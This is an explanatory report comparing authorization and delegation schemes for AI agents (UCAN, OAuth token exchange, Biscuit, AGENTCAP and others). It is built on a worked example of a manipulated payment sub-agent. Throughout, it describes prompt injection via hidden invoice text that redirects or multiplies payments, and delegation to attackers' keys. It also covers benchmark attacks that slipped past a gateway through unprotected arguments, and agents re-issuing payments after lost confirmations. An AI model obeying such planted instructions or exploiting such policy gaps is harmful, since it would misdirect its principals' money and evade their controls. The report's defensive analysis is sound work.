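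Every server that can make the payment must also share the record, and must check and update it in a single operation. Otherwise, two copies that arrive together could both pass before either server recorded the hash. *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), a draft for a different delegation protocol, relies on a single authoritative store for this reason. The draft does not protect against double spending offline or across separate organisations.

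Replay protection does not catch an agent that pays the same invoice twice, because the second invocation has a new nonce and therefore a new hash.

### The payment example

The table shows how the payment service handles six requests. All come from the sub-agent, though an attacker could have sent the last one. They are for 11 January unless the table gives another date.

| Request | Result | Reason |
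|---|---|---|
| €150 to the screw supplier | Accepted | Passes every step |
| €320 to the screw supplier | Refused at step 5 (policy) | Over the coordinator's €200 limit |
| A refund, with the command `/payment/refund` | Refused at step 4 (command) | Both delegations cover only `/payment/create` |
| €150 to an account that the company did not name | Refused at step 5 (policy) | Payee not on the company's list |
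| €150 to the screw supplier on 20 January | Refused at step 6 (time) | The coordinator's delegation expired on 18 January |
| The accepted invocation, sent again at 10:03 | Refused at step 8 (replay) | Hash already recorded |

The €320 payment and the late payment are within the company's limits, so the coordinator could allow them by signing a new delegation. It could not authorise the refund or the unknown payee.

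### Refusing an action and detecting misconduct

A refusal shows that a request exceeded its grant, but not why. The €320 request might come from a genuine invoice for a larger order of screws, in which case the coordinator set its limit too low. The sub-agent might have misread the number of screws as the price, or hidden text in the invoice might have caused it to request more. The payment service would receive an identical invocation in each case, so someone would have to check the invoice and the sub-agent's record of what it read to find the cause.

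The step at which a request fails is weak evidence of whether it was an attack. An invalid signature may result from forgery or from two programs encoding the same token differently. A replay may come from an attacker or from software that resent a payment after its connection timed out. A payment to an unknown account looks more suspicious, but suppliers sometimes change banks. A burst of requests to pay different unknown accounts would be stronger evidence of an attack than any single refusal, but UCAN has no rules for judging such patterns.

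Misconduct can also occur without the verifier refusing an invocation. If an attacker steals the sub-agent's private key, the attacker's invocations pass the same checks as the sub-agent's own. Zagidulin and Caballero warn that a clever prompt may extract a credential from an agent, and recommend that a more predictable program hold the key and sign on the agent's behalf. This would make theft harder, but a manipulated agent could still send that program a harmful payment to sign.

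### Receipts and audit logs

After a payment, the company will want evidence of what the payment service did, which UCAN calls a receipt. An early draft, *ucan invocation*, proposes that a receipt contain the hash of the invocation, the result, and the identity of the receipt's issuer, who must be the invocation's audience or someone acting for it. The service could issue one receipt when it queues a payment and another when the payment goes through. Because the receipt cites the invocation and the invocation cites its delegations, an auditor could trace the €150 payment back to the company's signature.

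The current UCAN invocation specification mentions attested receipts but does not define their fields. Zagidulin and Caballero conclude that UCAN does not sign responses. They contrast it with KYA-OS, another delegation system for agents, in which the server signs each response together with the request it answers. A company that wants signed receipts from a UCAN service would therefore have to agree on a format with that service.

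An invocation can also have a `cause` field, which cites the receipt that led to it. Suppose an invoice-reading service returns a receipt with the extracted payee and amount, and the sub-agent cites that receipt when requesting the payment. An investigator could then see whether the €320 came from the invoice reader or first appeared in the sub-agent's request. But the field is optional and the specification calls it a claim, so a manipulated agent could leave it out or cite an unrelated receipt.

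Receipts describe actions that a service carried out, so refused requests need a separate log. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes one for agents that reach their tools through MCP. It uses its own signed "mandates" rather than UCAN, and a proxy between the agent and its tools checks them before each call. Any call without a matching mandate fails. The proxy logs every decision, including refusals, with the mandates it applied and the result of each condition. For the €320 payment, such a log would show that the payee was acceptable and only the amount failed. If the invoice turned out to be genuine, the company could approve the payment afterwards. The approval would become a new signed record, and the original refusal would stay in the log.

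To make tampering visible, each record's hash depends on the one before it. If rᵢ is the content of record i and H is a hash function, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. If someone later edits the record of the €320 refusal, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The operator of the log could recompute them all, so Mandato's design has an outside service timestamp a summary of the log at regular intervals. Racioppi acknowledges that an operator could still suppress a record before the next timestamp, and suggests shorter intervals or a second signer. Mandato is still under construction, and Racioppi gives a plan for testing it but no results.

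A request that bypasses the verifier is neither checked nor logged. If nobody revoked the finance department's old login, the sub-agent could use it to pay the unknown account directly, and the UCAN records would look normal. Mandato addresses this by having the tools accept connections only from the proxy, which works as long as no other way in remains open. Racioppi's test plan includes comparing the calls that reach the tools with the calls in the log. The furniture company could similarly match its bank statement against its accepted invocations and look into any payment without a match.

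### Revoking a delegation

Suppose the company discovers on 12 January that the coordinator has been following hidden instructions. The company's delegation to the coordinator is valid until the end of the month, so the company needs to revoke it. The company signs an invocation of UCAN's revocation command, citing the delegation's hash, and sends the invocation to the payment service. From then on, any request that relies on the delegation fails at step 7, including requests from the sub-agent, whose chain passes through the coordinator.

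According to UCAN's revocation specification, anyone who issued a delegation in a chain can revoke that delegation or any later one. The company could therefore revoke the delegation that the coordinator signed for the sub-agent and leave the coordinator's own delegation in place. The coordinator could also revoke the sub-agent's delegation, but not the one it received from the company. An issuer can also let an outsider, such as a security team, revoke a particular delegation. Because an attacker might flood a service with pointless revocations, the service may ask for a path of delegations connecting the revoker to the token.

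A revocation is permanent. Services may receive revocations late or in different orders, and if a later message could cancel an earlier one, one service might accept a delegation that another rejects. Because each service only adds revocations to its list, services that have received the same revocations always reject the same delegations. If the company revoked the wrong delegation, it would issue a new one with a different nonce and therefore a different hash. UCAN has no temporary suspension, but the company could get the same effect by revoking a delegation and issuing a replacement that starts later. A service can delete a revocation once the delegation it cancels has expired.

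Revoking one delegation may not end an agent's access. The specification's analogy is a person with two cinema tickets, who can still get in after the cinema cancels one. If another department has separately authorised the sub-agent to pay a caterer, that chain remains valid because it doesn't pass through the coordinator. To cut off the sub-agent completely, the company has to find and revoke a link in every chain the sub-agent can use.

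Revocation does not undo past actions. The specification's example is an email, which nobody can unsend by revoking the right to send it. Similarly, if the coordinator paid a false invoice on 11 January, the company would have to recover the money through its bank or the supplier.

### When the verifier is offline

A verifier can check signatures, policies and expiry dates without a network connection, but it cannot detect a revocation that it hasn't received. Suppose the payment service runs in two data centres and one loses its connection on 12 January, just before the company's revocation arrives. The coordinator's chain would still pass the isolated data centre's checks, so that data centre could go on accepting payments to the two suppliers until the company's delegation expired at the end of the month, nearly three weeks later. Zagidulin and Caballero note that UCAN does not define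 what a service should do in this situation.

*Capability Chains vs UCAN*, a short critique, argues that UCAN "fails dangerously when offline" and proposes an alternative based on the protocol behind the social network Bluesky. In that system, each delegation is a record on the delegator's own server, and the verifier must fetch the record. The delegator revokes a delegation by deleting its record. If the verifier cannot find the record or reach the server, it refuses the request.

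UCAN's designers accept that their system can fail in this way because they wanted people to be able to keep working offline, which a rule refusing every request during an outage would prevent. The revocation specification therefore describes revocation as the last line of defence and recommends short validity periods, which a verifier can enforce without new information. If the company issued the coordinator a new delegation every morning, valid for 24 hours, the isolated data centre could accept payments for at most a day after the revocation.

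When a resource has a single location, the specification recommends keeping the revocation list there. For a payment service, this answers much of the criticism, because a server that can reach the account can also reach the list. The revocation still has to arrive at the payment service, so the company should ask the service to confirm receipt. Contrary to the critique, someone who possesses a UCAN also needs the right private key to use it.

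Under the critique's system, an outage at the furniture company's server would stop all its payments, including legitimate ones. That is probably acceptable for supplier invoices, which can wait a few hours, but the same dependence on a server would be a nuisance for someone editing a shared document on a train. UCAN allows a stricter rule where the risk justifies one. For example, the payment service could refuse all requests when its revocation list is more than, say, ten minutes old. Mandato has such a limit, and KYA-OS treats a delegation as revoked if the verifier cannot reach the list. A rule like this would give up some of UCAN's ability to work offline, but a payment service has little use for that ability.

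### Delegations that nobody reported

The company may not know about every agent that its revocation affects, because UCAN does not provide confinement, so the sub-agent can delegate to a third agent without telling anyone. The payment service sees the third agent's DID in the chain when that agent makes a request, but a malicious agent can conceal a delegation until it uses it.

This makes it hard to revoke the third agent's access on its own, because a revocation has to cite a specific delegation's hash. The company can still revoke a delegation it knows about, such as the one from the coordinator to the sub-agent. Everything the sub-agent passed on under that delegation then stops working, including delegations the company has never seen. Until then, the damage is limited because the third agent's requests have to satisfy the policies of both the company and the coordinator.

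Zagidulin and Caballero point out that a ban on further delegation would only hide the third agent. The sub-agent could share its private key instead, and the payment service would then receive only the sub-agent's signature. With an ordinary delegation, the third agent signs its own requests, so the company can at least find out afterwards which key signed the payment request and who authorised it.

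## The case for a central authorization server, and for other token formats

UCAN lets agents delegate without asking anyone, so the furniture company cannot list all the agents that hold its authority or cap what they spend in a month. An authorization server would help with both because it issues every token itself and can keep a record and refuse requests. OAuth works this way, and many people who work on login standards would rather extend it to AI agents than adopt a new format.

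### What a central server offers

The most obvious argument for OAuth is that people already use it. Zagidulin and Caballero report that almost all systems in production run on OAuth 2.0. The company's payment service probably supports it already, but would have to install a verifier to accept UCANs. *Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026) therefore describes how to apply existing standards to agents rather than defining a new protocol. MCP has also adopted OAuth as an option, but many tools have been slow to use any protection. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers, none of which authenticated its callers.

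A central server can also check each grant before it takes effect, because agents have to request grants from it. It can consult facts that no signed token contains, such as whether the company has approved a sub-agent or how much the company's agents have already spent. If each token covered a single payment, the server could stop issuing them once the month's total reached €3,000.

AAuth, a newer protocol for agents by the OAuth co-author Dick Hardt, relies even more on the server's judgement. A "Person Server" represents the user and keeps a log of the agent's task, which AAuth calls a mission. When one agent calls another, AAuth deliberately does not require the second to have less authority than the first. According to Zagidulin and Caballero, the reason given in its specification is that judging each request against the mission is more flexible than a fixed rule that authority can only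 shrink. An agent that may only read invoices could then call one that may pay them. But if the Person Server misjudges a request, the tokens have no outer limit to contain the mistake.

### A token exchange, step by step

OAuth's existing method for passing on authority is token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define in a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Suppose the finance manager has signed in and the coordinator holds a token from that login. To pay the screw supplier, it needs another token for the payment service:

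1. The coordinator sends the authorization server a subject token, which identifies the manager, and can add an actor token, which identifies the coordinator. It also names the payment service and the scope it wants, such as `payments:create`.
2. The server normally authenticates the coordinator. It then validates the tokens and applies the company's policy.
3. If the server objects, it returns an error. The error `invalid_target`, for example, means that it will not issue a token for that service.
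4. Otherwise, the server issues a new token. If the scope differs from the one the coordinator asked for, the server must state what it granted.
5. The coordinator sends the new token to the payment service with its request.

In the example that Jones and colleagues give, the new token lasts one minute. If the coordinator hands the job to the sub-agent, a further exchange could produce a token with these contents:

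```json
{
  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "exp": 1799661660,
  "act": {
    "sub": "sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "coordinator" }
  }
}
```

Here `sub` is the person whose rights the agent is using. The outer `act` identifies the current agent, and the inner `act` identifies the agent before it, so the payment service can record that the sub-agent paid on the manager's behalf. A UCAN chain identifies everyone by a key but does not show which keys belong to people and which to agents.

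Much of this is optional, though. Jones and colleagues distinguish delegation, in which the token names both parties, from impersonation, in which the payment service cannot tell the agent from the manager. The server's operator decides which kind to issue. A later IETF draft notes that the token lists earlier actors, such as the coordinator here, only for information, and that the standard does not define how to validate the whole path across several exchanges. An exchange also leaves the old token valid and does not firmly link it to the new one, so revoking the coordinator's token may not cancel the sub-agent's.

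The scope `payments:create` also doesn't specify a maximum amount. To add the €200 limit, the company would need Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for describing the permitted operation in structured fields.

### The cost of asking at every hop

Critics reply that developers will avoid a system that requires a request to the server at every hop. The easiest alternative is to give the next agent the token they already have. Zagidulin and Caballero describe people pasting an OAuth token into an agent's prompt so the agent can act as them. The company's logs then no longer distinguish the agent's actions from the person's, and revoking the agent's access also locks the person out. Zagidulin and Caballero call this practice increasingly common but give no figures, so the effect of per-hop requests on developers' behaviour is plausible but unmeasured.

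Such a token may also allow more than its user intended. Jones and colleagues explain that a request for several scopes at several services covers every scope at every service. If the coordinator uses a single request to ask for the right to read at the invoice archive and to pay at the payment service, it also asks for the right to read payments. Most OAuth tokens are also bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. OAuth can tie a token to its holder's key, as UCAN always does, but most deployments don't.

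Setting up a central server is a bigger burden than the delay it adds, because the server has to recognise every short-lived helper. No agent can pass on authority while the server is down. The delay is probably not the main obstacle, since two calls to a language model took 2.7 seconds in one of Prakash's tests, and an exchange lasting 0.05 seconds would add little to that.

The burden grows when agents work across organisations. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) explains the forthcoming standard for this. An agent asks its own company's authorization server for a short-lived grant addressed to the other company's server, then exchanges the grant there for an access token. The second server must already trust the first. With UCAN, one company can simply sign a delegation to the other's key.

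### The OAuth working group in autumn 2026

The IETF's OAuth working group has more proposals about agents than it can handle. According to *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher told a meeting on 1 June that 32 drafts about agents had appeared in six months, seven of them on the mechanics of delegation. Fletcher wanted a more capable mechanism than the subject and actor claims. Hardt doubted that OAuth had the right foundation for agents and reported three deployments of AAuth. The chair gave the group's existing documents priority over all the new ones.

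Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reports that the group held a series of online meetings in September and scheduled more for October. The 14 September meeting was about a proposal to replace bearer tokens with tokens tied to a key, using signed HTTP requests. Flanagan cautions that a proposal does not become a standard just because the group discusses it.

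Identity chaining, the method for working across organisations, is the furthest along. By August, the IETF's steering group had approved it, and it was on track to become a Proposed Standard.

DeCock also describes an early draft that would have a person approve risky transactions. Suppose the white text in the varnish invoice leads the agent to request a €4,800 payment to a new account. The payment service could refuse and return a signed description of the payment, which the agent could pass on but not alter without detection. The authorization server would then ask the finance manager, or whoever else had to approve, and issue a token for that exact payment only if they agreed. Today, the agent itself often asks for "human approval", and the payment service cannot check the answer.

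Other drafts would bring UCAN's main advantage into OAuth. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, proposes tokens that a holder can narrow offline, within limits on depth and lifetime. In June this was an individual draft with no formal standing in the IETF. The IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a September draft, takes a similar approach and is meant to converge with Niyikiza's. Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, puts a chain of narrowing links in an HTTP header. Kumar (2026), in *DAAP*, instead has the server narrow tokens through token exchange.

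On the group's mailing list, Neil raised a problem with Niyikiza's design. A parent token remains valid after an agent derives a narrower one from it, and only the last token seems to be tied to a key. An agent further down the chain might therefore send a parent token back to an earlier agent and get more authority than it should have. UCAN avoids this because using any delegation requires a signature from the recipient it names.

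### Whether to forbid further delegation

An authorization server can forbid further delegation by refusing the next exchange, and Niyikiza's tokens limit how long a chain can get. UCAN has neither control. Karp (2026) argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that such limits do more harm than good.

One of Karp's objections is that setting a limit on delegation depth requires knowing how someone else's business works. A maximum depth of three might suit a supplier until it adds a security step that needs a fourth level. A limit can also prevent people from narrowing authority. In Karp's example, somebody who can query and update a database has reached the maximum depth and wants to run a query with a program they don't fully trust. They cannot delegate only the right to query, so they are tempted to give the program their own credential, which also allows updates.

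Karp would instead attach a request such as "Please do not delegate" and ask anyone who disregards it to record a reason, so the company would learn where its rules got in the way. Zagidulin and Caballero, whose report lists Karp as a contributor, also don't consider the lack of a ban on delegation a fault. But they found no system that could express such a request. All of them either enforce a condition or leave it out.

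Karp expects most people to follow a policy unless it stops them from doing their job. A manipulated agent may not, which seems the strongest reason for a ban. If hidden text leads the sub-agent to sign a delegation to an attacker's key, the attacker can request payments until the chain expires, even if the company shuts the sub-agent down an hour later. Under a ban, the attacker would have to steal the sub-agent's key, which is hard if a separate program holds it, or send every request through the sub-agent, which would stop working after the shutdown. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also counts unbounded chains as a threat because they let agents launder authority.

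The company could get most of this protection without a ban in the token format. The program that holds the sub-agent's key could refuse to sign delegations, and the payment service could reject any chain with more than two delegations. These rules are reasonable for agents the company runs itself, but they would cause the problems Karp describes if applied to a supplier's agents.

### Macaroons and Biscuit

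A company that wants offline delegation has alternatives to UCAN. In a macaroon, a service that holds a secret key k computes a keyed hash, or HMAC, of the token's identifier. Each added condition cᵢ then goes through the same function, with the previous result as the key:

t₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

tᵢ = HMAC(tᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

The holder receives the identifier, the conditions and only the latest result. The holder can add another condition but cannot remove one, because that would require an earlier result, which the holder cannot work out. The payment service recomputes the results from k and checks that the last one matches the holder's.

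This works well when one service both issues and checks the tokens. If the company also wanted its bank to check them, the bank would need k and could then forge tokens. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, nevertheless builds its proposed "Delegation Capability Tokens" on macaroons. Prakash describes it as a position paper without a protocol or an implementation. The paper supports the principle that holders should be able to narrow their own authority, but it doesn't show that macaroons suit agents from different organisations.

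Biscuit removes the shared secret. The issuer signs the token's first block, which includes a new public key. The holder gets the matching private key and can use it to sign one more block, which includes another new public key, and so on. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the whole sequence. By default, though, a Biscuit is a bearer token, because a thief who copies it also gets the private key needed to extend it.

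Biscuit's conditions are written in Datalog, a logic language that works with facts and rules. It can express some limits that UCAN's policy language cannot, such as a payment no larger than the invoice total:

```
check if amount($a), invoice_total($t), $a <= $t;
```

The payment service would supply both facts and would still need a trustworthy source for the total. An attacker could also use a richer language to write a token with complicated rules that take the verifier a long time to evaluate.

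### AIP and its criticisms of UCAN

The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), one of several proposals with that name, uses an ordinary signed token for a single hop and a Biscuit token for longer chains. Each delegation in the Biscuit names both agents, narrows the authority and gives a reason. The verifier rejects an empty reason but does not check whether the reason is true. AIP also defines how agents send tokens over MCP and other protocols, and lets them add a signed report of the result and its cost.

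Prakash makes four criticisms of UCAN, most of which fit older versions better than 1.0.0-rc.1. The first is that UCAN's use of DIDs brings in blockchain infrastructure, but the current version requires only did:key, which needs no lookup. AIP does almost the same for short-lived agents, whose `aip:key` identifier is their public key.

Prakash also argues that nested tokens grow quadratically with the depth of delegation. If each hop adds b bytes and every token contains all the earlier ones, the nth token has nb bytes and the n tokens together have bn(n + 1)/2. In the current version of UCAN, delegations are separate and the invocation cites each one by its hash. Each citation adds about 40 bytes, so a chain of n delegations takes up roughly n(b + 40) bytes, which is linear growth, like AIP's. However, the verifier must already have the delegations or be able to fetch them.

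The complaint that UCAN's software centres on JavaScript and blockchain-related storage is partly fair. Developers can avoid JavaScript by using the Go libraries *go-ucan* and *ucantone*, which support version 1.0. But *ucantone* comes from a storage project, and Storacha was a storage company.

Prakash's last criticism is that UCAN capabilities are plain names such as `msg/send`, without conditions, budgets or time limits. This is no longer true. The company's delegation to the coordinator has a €500 limit and an expiry date. UCAN still has no running budget, but neither does AIP, so twenty payments of €150 could pass under either system. Prakash explains that a budget in AIP is a ceiling written into each token and that the verifier does not add up what the agent spends.

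Prakash measured AIP's speed on one computer. Over 100 runs at each depth, the Python version's tokens grew from 444 bytes with no delegations to 2,196 bytes with five, and checking the longest took 0.45 milliseconds. The Rust version took 0.75 milliseconds. In ten runs of a task in which one agent delegated to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP accounted for 2.4 milliseconds of an average 2.7 seconds. This is good evidence that checking signatures takes little time, but Prakash did not test UCAN or OAuth for comparison.

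The security test is less informative. Prakash tried six attacks 100 times each. AIP stopped all 600 attempts, while ordinary signed tokens stopped 400. The two attacks that got past ordinary tokens were delegating beyond the permitted depth and leaving the reason empty, both of which break rules that AIP adds. The checks are deterministic, so 100 repetitions show little more than one. None of the attacks involved an agent misusing a tool it was allowed to use, which Prakash considers outside what the token is meant to prevent.

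### InterSAGE and a comparison of the formats

InterSAGE puts limits into an agent's identity credentials. The agent's authority passes through four stages, from the developer to the running agent, and each stage can only narrow what the previous one allowed. If the developer of an invoice-reading program left out the right to make payments, a finance manager could not add it later. Zou and colleagues contrast this with AIP, which evaluates Datalog rules at each call. The difference seems smaller than they suggest, because AIP also puts its rules in signed blocks that later agents cannot remove. InterSAGE is a design, and Zou and colleagues leave benchmarks to later papers.

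| System | Who can verify | Who can narrow | How rules are expressed | How tokens grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | A service with the server's public key, or one that asks the server | The server | Scope names or structured fields | A new token at each exchange |
| UCAN | Anyone with the chain | Each delegate, offline | Comparisons with fixed values | One delegation per hop |
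| Macaroons | Services with the secret key | Any holder, offline | Conditions that the service interprets | One condition at a time |
| Biscuit | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Any holder, offline | Datalog | One block at a time |
| AIP, for chains | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Each delegate, up to a maximum depth | Datalog, usually from four templates | 340–380 bytes per delegation |
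| InterSAGE | Anyone with the issuers' public keys | Each stage, from developer to running agent | Signed limits and separate policies | Not yet measured |

### Choosing between them

The DIF evaluation by Zagidulin and Caballero is the broadest comparison so far. Five of its criteria concern delegation itself: narrowing, resistance to confused deputies, chaining, use across organisations and revocation. Only UCAN and zCaps, a similar format built on web standards, met all five. OAuth fully met only the criterion about use across organisations. It did better than UCAN on accountability, provided that agents' software authenticates with its own keys and not a shared password. DIF's steering committee has not yet approved the report. The report's criteria largely come from earlier work on capabilities, so capability systems would be expected to do well.

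Zagidulin and Caballero recommend combining systems. An ordinary login would establish who the finance manager is, a capability chain would carry the authority, and a fuller policy language would express the conditions. No standard yet connects these parts, so the company would have to connect them itself.

A central server is probably the better choice for the furniture company at first, because the company has only a few agents and one payment service, and its payments can wait if the server is down. With structured limits and tokens tied to keys, OAuth would give it most of the control it wants. UCAN would become more attractive if the coordinator started creating many short-lived helpers, or if suppliers' own agents needed to use the company's authority without having accounts on its server.

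## The case for adding live checks at a gateway

With either UCAN or OAuth, a token that limits each payment to €200 permits any number of payments up to that amount until the token expires. Suppose the sub-agent reads hidden text in an invoice and concludes that the screw supplier has ten unpaid invoices for €150 each. The sub-agent requests ten payments, all of them pass verification, and the company pays €1,500 that it doesn't owe. Hidden text in another invoice leads the sub-agent to send the screw supplier's €150 to the sandpaper supplier. That payment also passes verification, because both accounts are on the company's list.

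A UCAN policy cannot catch either mistake, because it only compares the values in one invocation with constants. Whether the tenth payment is excessive depends on the nine before it, and whether the sandpaper supplier is the right payee depends on where the sub-agent got the account number. Supporters of live checks therefore consider a signed scope necessary but not sufficient, and want to add a gateway, a checkpoint between an agent and its tools that every call must pass. The gateway records what the agent has read and done, and checks each new call against that record before letting it through.

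Many agents don't even have a signed scope. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public code of several widely used toolkits for building agents. By default, these toolkits let a developer choose which tools an agent can call, but don't check whether the values in each call are allowed. An agent with a payment tool can therefore pay any account unless the developer adds a check. A UCAN policy would check the payee and amount of each payment, but not the running total.

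Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, explains why a signature cannot enforce a limit on total spending. A token can state a budget of $2,500, but the token doesn't change when somebody spends the money, so every server that receives it reads the full $2,500. The limit works only if the servers share a record of what the agent has already spent. Schrock's text is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard, but this part of the argument doesn't depend on its protocol.

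### AGENTCAP's tokens and conditions

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) builds and tests a gateway for agents that use MCP. When the agent proposes a call, a wrapper around its tools sends a permission request to a policy engine, which either denies it or signs a token. A separate gateway checks the token before forwarding the call. The design assumes that the agent has no other route to its tools.

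Each token has thirteen fields. Nine list the token ID, agent ID, session ID, action, resource, the agent's declared intent, time of issue, expiry and number of calls allowed. The other four record the agent's trust score, the permissions it needed first, the groups of permissions it must not combine, and the log entry for the decision.

The policy engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold:

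1. The system has not sandboxed the agent, which would take away all its permissions.
2. The requested tool matches a permission in the policy's catalogue.
3. Any protected arguments come from an acceptable source.
4. The agent's declared intent is one that the policy allows for this permission.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already has valid tokens, in the same session, for any permissions that must come first.
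7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination.

In the example banking policy, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The agent must have permission to read the balance first, and the recipient is a protected argument. The agent declares its own intent, so condition 4 restricts the declaration to approved labels but does not establish what the agent is really doing.

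This would not stop the ten false payments by itself. The one-call budget applies to a single token, and none of the seven conditions depends on how many tokens the agent has already received, so the sub-agent could ask for ten. AGENTCAP's policy language also has no condition on payment size. The furniture company would still need something like UCAN's €200 limit, plus a record of its total spending.

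### Where an argument came from

AGENTCAP's main addition is a check on argument provenance, meaning the source of each value in a call. The policy's author marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's instructions and certain fields that the application controls. Free text from documents and tool results is untrusted. While the agent works, AGENTCAP records which values each source contained. It rejects a call if a protected argument appears only in untrusted sources.

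This works well against the original attack on the company. The new bank account appears only in the white text, so AGENTCAP would refuse the payment even without a list of approved accounts. It doesn't have to recognise the text as an attack or judge the model's reasoning. AGENTCAP accepts a value that appears in both trusted and untrusted sources, so an agent can still pay a supplier whom the user named.

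Invoices are a harder case because the company wants the agent to act on what suppliers write. If the company marked its supplier list as trusted, the sandpaper supplier's account would pass both the provenance check and the UCAN policy. To catch the switched payee, the company would need a trusted record of what each payment is for, in this case €150 for screws. Protecting the amount would make AGENTCAP refuse every payment if the figure appeared only in the invoice, but leaving it unprotected would mean hidden text could change €150 to €190.

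A furniture company probably has purchase orders, which would give the gateway a trusted payee and amount to compare with the invoice. But a gateway that looks up the purchase order could also fill in the payee and amount itself, leaving less reason to let a language model choose them. Provenance checks are most useful when trusted records determine some of the arguments and the agent has to work out the rest.

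### Combinations, delegation and trust

Permissions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination. An agent that can edit suppliers' bank details and also make payments could replace an approved account with an attacker's and then pay it. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* (Bucci, Caballero and Karp) lists this kind of delegation failure, in which an agent combines several grants to do more than any one of them was meant to allow. A UCAN verifier cannot prevent this, because it checks each invocation against a single chain.

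AGENTCAP issues all the tokens in a session, so it can refuse one that would complete a forbidden pair of permissions. It also checks the policy for mistakes before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, this check covered all 28 pairs and confirmed that no agent could read sensitive data and send messages outside the company at the same time. It also found that no agent could delete a customer's record, because a rule forbade combining the permission to delete with its own prerequisite.

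An agent can delegate an AGENTCAP token to another agent in the same session if the policy allows delegation between agents of those types. The new token keeps the same action and resource. It cannot allow more calls than its parent or last longer, and each delegation reduces the number of further delegations allowed. Unlike a UCAN delegation, it cannot add a stricter limit on the amount.

The rule for budgets compares each new token only with its parent, so by itself it would let a coordinator with three calls left give three to each of two helpers. In Schrock's draft, delegation transfers part of a budget instead of copying it, so the helpers' budgets together cannot exceed what the coordinator had. This also requires a shared record, since neither helper's token contains information about the other's.

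AGENTCAP also gives each agent a trust score t between 0 and 1, starting at 0.8. A normal outcome raises the score slightly, and an anomaly, such as a refused request, lowers it:

normal outcome: t′ = t + 0.01(1 − t)

anomaly: t′ = t(1 − 0.3)

Three anomalies in a row reduce the score from 0.8 to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. After the second anomaly, the agent loses permission to change anything, and after the third, AGENTCAP sandboxes it.

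These settings seem severe for an agent that makes honest mistakes. The example policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so a single refusal would block further payments. By the formula above, the agent would then need 79 normal outcomes to return to 0.8. An attacker could disrupt the company by sending a few invoices that provoke refusals. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings and found that AGENTCAP sandboxed a misbehaving agent after between one and ten anomalies. Each trial included only one legitimate request, which AGENTCAP allowed, so the trials provide little evidence of how often honest agents would lose access.

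### AGENTCAP's test results

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, each with and without AGENTCAP, on the 949 attacked cases in AgentDojo and the 1,054 in InjecAgent. Utility in the table is the share of the user's tasks the agent completed.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without and with AGENTCAP | Utility under attack without and with AGENTCAP | Utility lost when there was no attack |
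|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% | 2.0 points |

This is strong evidence that a gateway can block most standard injection attacks with modest drawbacks. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AGENTCAP also preserved more utility than Progent, in which the model writes the policy. The delay is negligible. Issuing a token took a median of 67 microseconds, checking it took 80, and a chain of three delegations took 151.

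Three kinds of attack still succeeded against GPT-4o. Some tried to make the agent write a misleading answer, which involves no tool call for a gateway to stop. Others changed an argument that the policy didn't protect, and others put the attacker's value in a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

The last two kinds are gaps in the policy, and they affect how to read the 0% for GPT-5.4. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao froze the policies before the tests, so the gaps that let attacks through with GPT-4o were presumably still there with GPT-5.4. The newer model may not have made the calls that would have got through. An attacker who knew about an unlabelled field could target it, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao didn't test attacks that adapt to the defence and leave them to future work.

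They also wrote the policies by hand, with access to the benchmark's task descriptions. For InjecAgent, they used its list of which tool each user task needs. A company rarely has such a complete description of its agents' future work, so its policy would probably refuse more legitimate calls or leave more gaps. Each figure comes from a single run, which makes the small differences in utility uncertain, but not the large falls in attack success.

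### When one approval leads to two payments

An agent can also overspend without an attacker. Suppose the finance manager approves a €4,800 payment to the varnish supplier, and the company gives the agent a single-use token. The payment goes through, but the connection fails before the agent receives confirmation. The agent treats the payment as failed and requests another token. If the issuer records only that the first token has been used, it may issue a second one, and the company pays €9,600.

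Xu, Fan and colleagues call this semantic replay in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026). They tested agents from three model families on 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome, and ran each combination three times. In 39.8% of the 10,152 runs, the agent requested an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, and lowest, at 24%, when another agent took over or the agent restarted. Because the tests made every outcome uncertain, these rates don't estimate how often agents repeat payments in ordinary use.

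Their solution, CapLease, records the use of an approval instead of the use of a token. It identifies the approval by the user, the exact action and the user's confirmation. A request for a second token under the same approval therefore leads back to the existing record. For the varnish payment, CapLease would work as follows:

1. When the manager approves the payment, CapLease creates a record in the "issued" state. The record allows one use.
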